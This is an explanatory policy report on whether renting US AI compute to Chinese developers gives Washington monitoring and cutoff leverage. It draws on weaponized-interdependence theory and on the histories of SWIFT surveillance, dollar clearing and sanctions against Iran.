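# Remote compute access as monitoring leverage over foreign AI development

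## Renting AI chips across borders and the case for watching those who rent

When a rival wants advanced AI chips, a country whose companies own most of the best ones can allow sales, forbid them, or let its companies keep the chips and rent out their computing power over the internet. Advocates of renting argue that it also gives the owner's government a way to watch the rival, because a company that runs the chips can find out who its customers are and how much computing they do, and can cut off their access. Almost all of the debate concerns the United States and China. It draws on a precedent in finance, where the United States has used international payment systems to monitor foreign banks' business and shut some banks out.

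### Chips, data centres and rented compute

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple calculations at once, as modern AI models require. The best known come from the American company Nvidia, whose successive generations include the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell. Leading models need many chips, so thousands are housed together in data centres, buildings with the necessary electricity, cooling and cabling. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, the biggest models used tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips by December 2025.

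Training a model means running huge amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. The chips have to exchange these adjustments constantly, so a developer wants them close together with very fast links. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. A busy service may need more chips in total for inference than for training, but each copy of the model needs only a small group of them, and the copies can be in different cities. Much computing also goes to experiments. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models.

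Data centres cost so much to build that many developers rent chips instead. The customer, who may be on another continent, reserves a number of chips, sends its program and data over the internet, and collects the results the same way. The industry calls this cloud computing, or infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Rented compute is computing power on AI chips that a customer uses over a network without owning the chips. The company that operates the chips is the provider, the customer is the renter, and the country where the chips are located is the host country. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that a Shanghai start-up has trained its systems on Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Indonesian site is a third-country data centre, meaning one outside both the United States and the renter's home country.

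A company that rents AI chips can run its own programs on them, including one that trains a new model, and copy the weights home at the end. Unlike a buyer, it cannot move the chips, resell them, or add them to a larger stock. A company can also pay for access to somebody else's finished model, as chatbot subscribers do, in which case it sends requests and receives answers but never gets the weights. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes that last kind of service from its definition of a compute provider, and the case for watching renters likewise concerns customers who run their own programs.

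### Why Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies rent advanced AI chips largely because they cannot freely buy them. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send these chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse most applications. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), lists weapons design, military planning and the surveillance of citizens among the uses BIS wanted to hinder. But it covered only physical shipments of chips. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in 2023 that BIS considered cloud computing a service, and services fell outside the export regulations. Even a Chinese-owned data centre in Virginia could buy the restricted chips, because they never left the United States.

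The limits on sales have since loosened a little. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips, up to the H200 and its equivalents. Blackwell chips stayed off limits to Chinese buyers, and H200 licences were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer (King, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, May 2026). Renters faced no such cap and could use Blackwells until November 2026, when the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power.

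### The 2023 comment by Heim and Egan

The gap drew attention within months. In a conversation published in February 2023, Lennart Heim, who studies computing power as a policy tool, and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, discussed how export controls should treat cloud computing (Welch and Schneider, *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations*, 2023). BIS asked the public a version of this question that autumn. Heim and Janet Egan, then a Harvard Kennedy School student on leave from the Australian government, responded on 15 December.

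Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, start from what a government loses when a chip leaves the country. A few chips give a Chinese buyer nothing much that it lacks, they reason, yet buyers can pile up small purchases into a large cluster, so a rule about physical chips has to be crude. A rented chip supplies computing power only for as long as the provider allows. They compare the two on four kinds of control:

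| Kind of control | Chips sold abroad | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | Yes for the first destination, with no direct control over later resale | Yes, if providers check their end users well enough |
| Who uses the chips | Limited to the first sale | Possible, through continuing identity checks |
| What the user does with them | None once the chips have gone | Possible, since the volume of use indicates the scale of a project |
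| Changing or stopping use later | None | High: providers can restrict access at any time |

Control over users is "possible" only if the government imposes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which, as in banking, require providers to verify who a customer is and who owns or controls it. In 2023, as CSET had pointed out, providers had no duty even to collect their customers' locations. Control over use is weaker still. Heim and Egan concede that providers can hardly verify a customer's stated purpose, and that some sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for the provider to inspect the computation. They also note that control over sold chips might improve one day if designers build controls into the hardware.

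The scheme relies on billing. Providers charge by the chip-hour, and multiplying chip-hours by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in any one job, since the customer may have divided the hours among several. Heim and Egan proposed identity checks for any customer that reached 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold taken from an executive order President Biden had signed that October, with warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it. By their estimate, a training run of that size in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of capacity. That comes to about 69 million chip-hours, or some $350 million at the $5 an hour they assumed, an order that a provider would find hard to overlook.

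American providers would refuse jobs above the threshold from customers on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. They would report smaller jobs to the government as half-yearly totals for each region. A jump in small jobs from China might mean that a developer was splitting up a large run to stay under the threshold, or sending minor work abroad to free its own chips for training.

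Heim and Egan advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They thought American providers would lose market share, China would be encouraged to develop its own capabilities, and demand would move to countries with laxer rules. They called rented compute "a useful chokepoint for strategic oversight and control" and argued that a government that restricted it too broadly would give up intelligence and leverage. Their case for waiting also relied on American companies building the next generation of models first, as they expected. The US government would then learn how dangerous such models were before a Chinese renter had trained one, and could cut off access quickly. This works only if American companies keep their lead and the government learns of the danger before the renter's training run ends.

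CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, a reply to the same request from BIS, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It recommends against controls on American providers, partly because few Chinese companies probably needed those providers yet, as the gap between Chinese and foreign computing was still small. It also lists "loss of visibility into China's AI developments" among the drawbacks of a ban. The following March, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, expanded the scheme into a general role for providers. They compared this role to the duties of airlines, which must keep passenger records, verify identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

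### Rent, not sell

In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Soon afterwards, on 15 August, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, argued that renting chips to China was a better bargain than selling them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reposted the commentary, and CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) lists it among pieces by five analysts, including Heim and Egan.

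Once America sells chips, they are "gone forever", in the commentary's phrase, into data centres with unknown users. If companies such as Amazon and Microsoft kept the chips and rented them out, they could end access at any stage and check customers for links to the Chinese military. Customers would also find it much harder to pass their access on to others. American industry would earn twice, once when a provider bought the chip and again from the rent. Each contract renewal would also be a chance to negotiate, whereas chip buyers return only every three to four years.

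The point about renewals depends on the length of the contracts. Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power planned for South-East Asia for five to seven years, which is longer than the working life RAND gives for a chip. On those terms, a renter would renew less often than a buyer would replace its chips. The leverage would have to come from a government's power to interrupt a contract already running.

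A larger difficulty is that the case for renting depends on the alternative. Heim and Egan compared it with a ban on renting, when the chips themselves were already under embargo, while RAND compared it with selling the chips. Renting gives a Chinese developer less than ownership would, but more than it would have if it could neither buy nor rent, so a reader can accept the whole case against H20 sales and still want rentals to stop. Supporters of cloud controls in Congress hold a similar view. Tan reports that they find it inconsistent to restrict the chips but leave their computing power open to anyone with a network connection.

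Selling chips to China also had defenders. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), published the same day as the RAND commentary, warns that denying China American-designed chips will push it to improve its own. Other analysts doubted that sales would keep it from doing so. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) calls lasting dependence unlikely, and an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, points to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer that trains on American chips while adapting its software to run models on Chinese ones. The same doubt applies to renting, because a customer whose software works on either kind of chip can stop renting American chips at least as easily as it can stop buying them, and it has no hardware to write off.

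In May 2026 Tan suggested that Washington's long failure to restrict rentals might have a strategic purpose. Open access let the government observe Chinese companies' work and keep the threat of restrictions in reserve. Tan also warned, as the earlier writings did not, that the government can carry out this threat only once.

### The argument in six premises

Together, these writings make a case for renting AI chips to a rival as a way to watch and restrain it. That case holds only if all of the following are true.

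1. The supplier state controls a hub, a point in a network through which so much traffic passes that others cannot easily avoid it. By King's count American cloud providers held about 80 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing power at the end of 2025. The premise is false if a renter can still find enough comparable chips with a provider that Washington has no power to command.

2. The supplier can see what matters. Observability is how much an outsider can learn about a renter's identity, scale of work and purpose. If the danger lies in the purpose and the records show only a name and a bill, the premise fails. It fails too if the records never reach the government. King knew of no provider that shared figures on Chinese rentals with it, and could place the total only somewhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents (amounts of computing power expressed as a number of H100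 chips).

3. The supplier can credibly cut access. Leverage is the ability to change a rival's behaviour by threatening to withdraw something it needs. A renter that could replace the lost computing power within weeks would have little to fear. Nor would one that expected Washington to flinch at the lost revenue, the complaints of host countries or Chinese retaliation.

4. The renter gains less than the supplier learns and can later withhold. Capability transfer is what a renter gains and keeps, compared with what it would have had without the rental. These quantities have no common unit, but some cases are clear. If a Chinese developer goes home with the weights of a leading model and Washington has learned only the number of chip-hours it took, the supplier has lost on the exchange.

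5. Evasion is limited. Renters can hide behind shell companies or spread their work over several providers, and the argument can survive some of that. It cannot survive if training runs large enough to worry about go unnoticed.

6. The renter does not leave. Any customer that knows it is under watch, and under threat, has a reason to build its own chips and data centres. The premise is false if that reason speeds up the work so much that the renter is gone before the supplier has had much use of the hub. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably already prefer third-country data centres to American ones because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

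Some of these conditions are hard to meet together. A threat to cut access is effective against a renter that does much of its work on rented chips, but such a renter also gains a great deal from them. A renter that uses them only lightly gains less, but it also has less to lose and reveals less. Much also depends on when the supplier acts, because cutting access stops the next training run and any service the renter operates on those chips, but the renter keeps any finished weights. If a government waits for proof that a model is dangerous, the renter may already have copied it home.

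## How control of a network lets a state watch and exclude others

Two central ideas in the case for renting, the hub and the threat to close it, come from a theory of economic power. The political scientists Farrell and Newman set out the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article in *International Security*. They argue that the links between national economies tend to run through a few central points, and that a government with authority over one of them can use it to learn about other countries or shut them out. Companies built most of these networks to save money, and governments later noticed that they could also use them in these ways.

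### Trade as power over others

Economists had long known that trade can give one country power over another. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman worked out how a government could use trade to gain such power. Eichengreen (2026) explains Hirschman's "influence effect" as a dominant state's ability to arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, and those goods make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports. Both lose if the trade stops, but only the small country has a crisis. Because both governments know this, the large country has leverage when they disagree.

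Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued in *Power and Interdependence* (1977) that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the less vulnerable one has the advantage. They distinguished vulnerability, the harm that remains after a country has adapted, from sensitivity, the harm it suffers before it has had time to change its policies. A developer that suddenly loses its rented chips is sensitive to the loss, but its vulnerability depends on what it can rent, buy or build by the following year. Keohane and Nye expected the world's networks to have several competing hubs, however, and the inequalities to shrink over time.

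Farrell and Newman disagreed and moved the argument from pairs of countries to whole networks. Hirschman's small country can look for another customer, but a bank that leaves the network all other banks use has nobody left to deal with. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020), the introduction to a collection Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman, describes this as a difference in the number of exits, because a country can leave a two-way relationship more easily than a system. A state that controls a network also has power over dealings between other countries in which it takes no part.

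### Why networks grow lopsided

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In real economic networks, a few nodes have a great many ties and most have very few, whereas ties formed at random would give most nodes roughly the same number. Farrell and Newman give several reasons for this. The simplest is that newcomers tend to connect to nodes that are already well connected. In the standard mathematical model of this process, a node with ten ties is ten times as likely to attract the next newcomer as a node with one, so early leads grow. Network effects also concentrate ties, because a messaging service is worth more to each user the more people it can reach. Operators save money by sending traffic through a central exchange. Firms at the centre also learn faster from the business they handle, which attracts more partners.

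A better competitor may fail to displace an established hub. Someone who dislikes Facebook gains little by leaving unless their friends leave at the same time. The internet also came to depend on a few hubs, with about 300 cables carrying 97 per cent of the traffic between continents. Its designers had meant traffic to find a way round any blockage, and in the 1990s many people thought no government could control it. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of the cables near Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down.

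### Six banks and an exchange

Suppose six banks in six countries all need to send each other payment messages. Connecting every pair directly would take fifteen lines, while connecting each bank to a central exchange would take six. The exchange is cheaper, so the banks use it. Every message between them then passes through one building, and one government has legal authority over that building.

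The panopticon effect is the information a state gains by having legal authority over a hub. Farrell and Newman took the name from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building, usually a prison, in which one person could observe everybody else. With fifteen separate lines, a government that could inspect only bank A's records would learn about A's five relationships. With the exchange, it can learn about all fifteen by giving an order to one company. That includes payments between E and F, which may be on the other side of the world and have no dealings with that government.

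The chokepoint effect is the power a state gains from being able to exclude others from a hub. Suppose six banks, A to F, send messages to each other through one exchange, and a government has authority over both the exchange and bank A. If the government orders the exchange to drop F, F loses all five partners at once, while the other five banks can still deal with each other. If the banks were connected by separate lines instead, the government could only order A to stop dealing with F. F would keep four partners, any of which might pass its messages on to A. F can build its own exchange, but it needs the other banks to join, and they have little reason to do so while the old one works for them.

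Network analysts measure this kind of position by betweenness centrality, roughly the share of the shortest routes between other nodes that run through a given one. The exchange scores 100 per cent and each bank scores zero. Stuster (2021), reviewing the collection in *The New Network Literature*, identifies betweenness centrality as the property that Farrell and Newman's theory is about.

### Two conditions for using a hub

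The first condition is legal or physical authority over the hub. Two governments that share this authority may have to act together, as the United States and the European Union did in 2012 when they got SWIFT, the Belgium-based interbank messaging service, to disconnect Iranian banks.

The second is domestic institutions that let the state use the hub, namely agencies with the necessary powers and laws that do not forbid it. The European Union had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could make little use of the banks and payment services on its territory. European privacy laws also limited the data that internet companies could collect or keep, which limited what European governments could get from them.

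A government may be able to watch others through a network without being able to exclude them from it. Farrell and Newman give the internet as an example. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used its position in the network to watch on a huge scale. Under the PRISM programme, it could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. The National Security Agency (NSA) also copied traffic from exchange points and from the places where undersea cables come ashore.

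But the United States hardly ever cut anyone off. It had committed to keeping online business largely free of government control, so it had few legal means of making companies exclude people. Successive administrations also believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American firms, and they exempted some communications technology from the sanctions on Iran. The United States could hardly have persuaded others to leave the internet alone if it had openly used it as a weapon.

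The United States has authority over the main providers of rented compute but, as far as King knew in May 2026, had not obtained any figures on Chinese rentals through that authority.

### Watching and excluding get in each other's way

A government that meets both conditions still cannot use both effects freely, because it can watch a rival only while the rival stays on the network. Excluding the rival ends the watching, and threatening to exclude it gives it a reason to leave first.

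Suppose bank F belongs to a rival power, and the government that controls the exchange can watch F secretly, watch it openly, or exclude it.

If the government watches secretly, F keeps sending everything it would have sent anyway, so the records are as complete as they can be. F also grows more dependent each year, so a later exclusion would hurt more, and the government can switch to open watching at any time. But secret watching deters nobody, and what the government learns is hard to use. If it arrests someone F has been paying, F may guess how it knew. Secrets also leak. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, released documents about American internet surveillance. They caused an uproar at home and abroad, and Washington accepted new legal limits on its access to Americans' data. The affair also added to the pressure on Washington to give up its authority over the body that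 manages internet domain names, which it did in 2016.

The government can make open watching a condition of access, and the other banks may accept this as fair. Open watching also gives F a reason to behave well, at least on the exchange. But F will try to send its sensitive payments another way and leave the routine ones on the exchange, so its records will improve more than its conduct. The government also can no longer watch the same traffic secretly, and it has reminded F that it could be excluded, so F may start to prepare for that. The identity checks that Heim and Egan proposed for cloud providers are a form of open watching, since a provider cannot verify who owns a customer without the customer noticing.

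Excluding F does most of its harm at the start, before F has found substitutes. It also ends both kinds of watching just when the government has most reason to wonder what F is doing. If the government later lets F back in, F will probably return with a backup and more careful habits. The other banks will have noticed the exclusion, and some may want backups too.

Even threatening to exclude F can lead it to leave, which would stop the government from watching it through the exchange. F will respond only to a threat it believes, but believing the threat also gives it reason to prepare for exclusion. In a hypothetical case, suppose the exchange is worth $100 million a year more to F than the next best way of sending payments. Being watched costs F the equivalent of $20 million a year, and a sudden exclusion would cost it $400 million. If F puts the chance of exclusion at 10 per cent a year,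 its expected loss from exclusion is $40 million a year, and it is still $40 million better off staying. If a threat raises F's estimate to 25 per cent, the expected loss is $100 million and F would do better to leave.

Suppose F can also maintain a backup for $40 million a year, which would cut the cost of exclusion from $400 million to $100 million. At a 10 per cent risk of exclusion, the backup is not worth the money. At 25 per cent, it is F's best option and leaves it $15 million ahead. F then stays and the government can still watch it, but the threat of exclusion is weaker because exclusion would cost F only a quarter as much.

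The government can soften this effect by telling F exactly what would lead to exclusion, so that F can avoid it. That only works if F trusts the government not to exclude it on other grounds, and a rival has little reason to trust it.

An early example is Britain, which before the First World War had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on. Its planners prepared to use this to disrupt enemy economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless, which didn't need British cables.

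Drezner adds that a hub may form partly because its owner has not yet understood its power. Countries join a network more readily if nobody has used it against them, and their confidence grows the longer this remains true. US Treasury officials resisted the first moves towards financial sanctions, which they thought would be counterproductive, and were later surprised by how powerful the sanctions were. Once a government has used a hub against other countries, it will struggle to regain their confidence. Drezner also suggests that countries are warier of networks run by governments, such as Russia's gas pipelines, than of those run by companies. If so, American cloud providers may lose foreign customers as they come to look more like part of the US government.

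### Is rented compute a network at all?

Drezner complains that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized". Farrell and Newman share this worry in *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, the collection's closing chapter, and try to distinguish traditional sanctions, which deny a target access to a country's own market, from newer ones, which deny it access to the networks beneath the world economy. Their original article had already set aside goods with many suppliers and no central infrastructure, such as oil. An oil buyer can usually find another seller, so nobody has a single point of control.

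It is hard to say whether a provider of rented compute is a network hub. A developer training a model needs the provider's chips but not its other customers. It can therefore leave an American provider without persuading anyone else to move, and it loses only the chips and the time it takes to transfer its work. Farrell and Newman called cloud providers central hubs, and cited an estimate that 70 per cent of the world's web traffic went through Amazon's cloud business in northern Virginia, but that describes websites and online services, which are useful because other people can reach them.

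American power over Chinese renters is therefore more like the power of Hirschman's large trading partner than that of the exchange in the six-bank network. It can still be great if comparable chips are scarce elsewhere, but it lasts only as long as the scarcity, because the presence of other users does not keep a renter from leaving. Heim and Egan's description of rented compute as a "chokepoint" is right about the power to refuse service, but a renter is less locked in than a bank.

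Drezner expects hubs to last longer where a competitor would have to make massive fixed investments, and to be more fragile where new inventions can disrupt the industry. AI computing has both features, since data centres are very expensive and the chips inside them change every few years.

### Does exclusion change what a rival does?

Control of a hub makes coercion easier to attempt, since a government needs fewer allies and loses less itself, but Drezner finds no sign that it makes coercion more likely to succeed. When Drezner wrote, the Trump administration's financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, though its threats against European companies that dealt with sanctioned countries had worked. According to Stuster, two contributors to the collection make similar points. Thomas Oatley considers why financial sanctions worked better against terrorist groups and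 in bringing Iran to negotiate than against a power like Russia. Bruce Jentleson argues that Farrell and Newman measure a state's power and pay too little attention to whether it gets what it wants.

Older research on sanctions suggests that a target is more likely to concede if the demands are clear and it expects little further conflict. If it expects more conflict, conceding now may only invite further demands. China expects a great deal of further conflict with the United States, so on this view it is among the targets least likely to concede.

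There are two partial answers. First, Drezner grants that information from a hub may help a government aim its coercion better. Second, a government may not need a concession. If it wants to slow a rival's AI work, it partly succeeds as soon as the rival has fewer chips, whether or not Beijing changes a policy. The second answer supports the case for exclusion more than the case for renting as leverage, which depends on the rival changing its behavior to keep its access.

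Exclusion can also be expensive for the state that does it. In another chapter that Stuster discusses, Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde examine the American decision to remove Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme. Turkish companies made parts for the aircraft, and finding new suppliers would probably cost more than $1.5 billion. If the United States excluded Chinese renters, American cloud providers would lose the revenue they bring in.

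### Overuse, or mere existence?

Contributors to the collection disagree about why countries leave a network. The historian Harold James blames frequent use of its hubs as weapons: "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse." Russia's gas exports fit this view, since Russia's provocations encouraged European countries to look for other supplies. Stuster doubts that use matters so much, because a rising power would build its own institutions anyway, and knowing that the United States could watch or exclude it should be reason enough.

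Each side has some evidence. Europe set up a separate payment channel for trade with Iran only after Washington reimposed sanctions in 2018, as James would predict, although many European companies left Iran anyway. China's Belt and Road Initiative, which builds ports, railways and power projects abroad, looks more like the ordinary expansion Stuster has in mind. The answer matters a lot for policy, because a government that holds back can keep its hub for longer if using it drives rivals away. If the hub's existence is enough to drive them away, restraint gains little and the government might as well use the hub while it can.

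Stuster also thinks Farrell and Newman are unfair to the earlier writers on interdependence, who never expected countries to stop competing. Keohane's idea of cooperation included a good deal of conflict. Stuster's larger worry is that rivals who build separate networks will have less to lose by fighting each other. Norrlof (2025) similarly expects that using economic links as weapons will split world trade into rival blocs.

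### When others control hubs too

As late as 2020, Drezner wrote that the United States had used this kind of power far more often than it had been the target of it. China had withheld rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, from Japan during a dispute in 2010. Drezner considers that an apparent success that weakened China's power to coerce in the long run.

Fifteen years later, in April 2025, China used rare earths against the United States by requiring export licences for several of them. In June the two governments announced a framework deal under which each would ease some of its restrictions. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published that year, Farrell and Newman treat the deal as "the true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence". The United States was now facing such pressure itself. They expect sanctions, export measures and attacks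 on supply chains to shape the new era.

The rare-earth episode also suggests that a country can overuse its control of a hub and still have considerable power over it many years later. Washington may therefore be able to threaten Chinese renters of computing power more than once before they have an alternative. But it now has to expect retaliation, so before cutting them off it has to work out how long the United States could manage without the supplies China might withhold.

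## SWIFT and dollar clearing: what watching and cutting off achieved

In banking, the United States has monitored others and cut them off through two systems that people often confuse. SWIFT carries messages between banks and holds no money. Dollar clearing moves money through accounts that foreign banks keep with banks in the United States. A bank can lose access to one system and keep the other, and different governments have authority over each.

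### One payment, step by step

Banks created SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, partly to avoid American control. In the early 1970s banks sent payment instructions by telex, and a single payment abroad could take more than ten messages. Citibank was developing its own replacement for telex, and European banks feared an American monopoly. In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative based in Belgium. By 2020 it linked more than 11,000 institutions and carried about 38 million messages a day, according to *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023).

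A message alone pays nobody. To pay in dollars, a foreign bank usually needs a dollar account at a bank in the United States, which it calls its correspondent bank. The economists Matvos and Neiman (2026), in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*, studied how these relationships change under sanctions. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago illustrates their work with a fertiliser producer in Belarus that sells to a customer in Azerbaijan and asks for dollars. The payment goes roughly like this:

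| Step | Does US law apply? |
|---|---|
| The customer tells its bank in Azerbaijan to pay the producer | Not directly |
| The Azerbaijani bank sends an instruction over SWIFT to JPMorgan Chase, its correspondent | Partly: SWIFT is under Belgian and EU law, but the United States obtains some of its records |
| JPMorgan takes the sum out of the Azerbaijani bank's dollar account | Yes |
| JPMorgan pays Citibank through the accounts both hold at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | Yes |
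| Citibank adds the sum to the Belarusian bank's dollar account and confirms this over SWIFT | Yes |
| The Belarusian bank pays the producer | Not directly |

Half the steps take place inside American banks, even though neither company is American and the fertiliser never enters the United States. If the US Treasury has put the producer or its bank on a sanctions list, the American banks have to stop the payment and may have to freeze the money. They also generally have to collect details of who is paying whom, so clearing gives the US government a way to monitor payments as well as block them.

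If the two companies agreed on euros instead, the clearing would happen in Europe, but the messages would still go over SWIFT. If the Belarusian bank lost SWIFT but kept its account at Citibank, it could send instructions by fax or some other slow channel. Without the account, it could still send SWIFT messages, but no American bank would move dollars for it.

Switching from dollars to another currency is difficult. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90 per cent have one for dollars and only 34 per cent have one for Chinese yuan.

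### From secret subpoenas to a treaty

Governments wanted SWIFT's records well before 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access, and SWIFT refused. Its managers argued that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks. Farrell and Newman recount that SWIFT resisted such pressure for much of the decade.

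SWIFT gave way after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That October, the US Treasury secretly began issuing subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for records, under what became the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program. SWIFT kept a complete copy of its messages at a data centre in Virginia, so it could hardly argue that they were outside US jurisdiction. At first it handed over every message from a given period, but later subpoenas specified dates and countries. A payment message names the payer and the payee, so an analyst could start from one suspect and find associates nobody had suspected.

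American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. It was legal in the United States, but European authorities suspected that it broke their privacy laws. The Treasury had received details of millions of messages, many about people who were not American. In June 2007 the Treasury agreed to use the data only against terrorism, keep it for no more than five years and let EU officials monitor the work.

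SWIFT also split its network into European and American zones from 1 January 2010, and most countries chose the European one. The US government could no longer get their messages by subpoena, so it needed a treaty. The European Parliament rejected the first version. Senior US officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, argued for the programme, and the Parliament accepted a revised text in July 2010.

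Under this agreement, the US Treasury still receives some of the traffic in the European zone, although Cipriani and colleagues describe that traffic as closed to American surveillance. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks every request for data. Treasury analysts must state a link to terrorism before each search, and overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block the search. European police may also request searches.

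Secret watching therefore lasted less than five years. Afterwards Washington had to limit its searches and share the results, but it kept the programme.

### What the searches produced

The fullest recent account is the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022). In the three years it covers, to November 2021, Treasury analysts made 29,807 searches. The overseers questioned 697 and blocked 114 as too broad. European authorities asked for 508 searches and received 47,845 leads (information that might help an investigation). The Treasury volunteered another 10,884.

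Some of these leads concerned people who had gone to fight in Syria and the networks that paid for their travel. Others helped investigators after an attack in Vienna. For the period from 2016 to 2018, Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes transatlantic cooperation in terrorist finance tracking* mentions contributions to investigations of the attacks in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku.

European demand is probably better evidence of the programme's value than any of these cases. The Treasury chose which cases to present and had an interest in presenting successes. European police had no duty to use the programme, yet their requests for searches rose from 15 in the six months covered by the first review to about 14 a month by the sixth review.

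None of this shows how many attacks the programme prevented. Nobody can rerun an investigation to see how it would have gone without the data, and the Treasury told the reviewers that European countries often failed to report whether a lead had been useful. Much of the evidence is also secret. The European Commission found "convincing indications" of value in its first review but asked for more public information, including the volume of data. More than ten years later, the Treasury still refused to publish detailed volumes, arguing that terrorists could use them to work out which kinds of message to avoid in which regions.

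Of the 508 European requests, 202 found nothing. The Treasury points out that investigators may learn even from an empty result that a suspect is not using ordinary banks. Plenty of terrorist money moves outside them. *FATF Releases Major Update on Terrorist Financing Risks*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, lists cash couriers, virtual assets and hawala, a network of informal money brokers. The reviews do not show whether the 2006 disclosure pushed more money into these channels.

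The programme is an imperfect model for watching a rival state, because terrorist groups could hide from SWIFT but could not build a replacement, as a state might. The agreement also prevents the Treasury from using the data to support most kinds of exclusion. For example, the Treasury may not search the data for evidence that an Iranian bank broke sanctions unless it can show a link to terrorism.

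### Iran loses SWIFT, and gets it back

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other institutions in Iran used SWIFT. An American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, campaigned to have them removed, and on 2 February 2012 the US Senate Banking Committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving them. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list on 15 March. Two days later SWIFT disconnected those banks, about 30 in all according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Iranian banks that the EU had not listed could stay connected. SWIFT's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" (SWIFT, 2012).

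A 2021 article from the Carnegie Endowment reports that Iran then lost almost half its oil export revenue and 30 per cent of its foreign trade. Losing SWIFT cannot by itself explain these figures, although people often quote them as its effect. In January 2012 the EU had agreed to stop buying Iranian oil and to freeze assets of Iran's central bank. Under a US law passed in December 2011, foreign banks could lose their American accounts if they handled certain payments for that central bank.

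The embargo removed European customers, while the banking measures made it harder for the remaining customers to pay and for Iran to spend what it earned. Because all these measures reduced the same revenue, the totals are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

Iran did change its behaviour, accepting interim limits on its nuclear programme in November 2013 and a full agreement in July 2015. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, made clear during the talks that ending the SWIFT ban was a priority. In January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had carried out the agreed measures, the EU lifted its ban and SWIFT reconnected many of the banks.

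Iran is the best example of exclusion from SWIFT helping to win a concession. But the exclusion was part of a much larger sanctions package, and the demand was fairly narrow. Iran had to limit its nuclear work, and it could see what it would get in return.

### BNP Paribas and the threat to a dollar account

While those talks were going on, American prosecutors showed what a bank could lose by helping a country under US sanctions. In June 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to plead guilty to breaking US sanctions and pay almost $9 billion. Between 2004 and 2012 it had moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. New York's banking regulator also barred the parts of the business most involved from clearing dollars through the bank's New York branch for a year.

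The French government protested that the penalty was disproportionate, and French officials pointed out that European law had allowed the payments. These objections made little difference. BNP Paribas could have survived without its Sudanese clients, but a large international bank that cannot clear dollars loses much of its other business too. ACTEC Foundation's *The Future of Financial Warfare* explains that private banks obey American sanctions, whatever their own governments think, because any bank that wants to serve clients across borders needs access to dollars.

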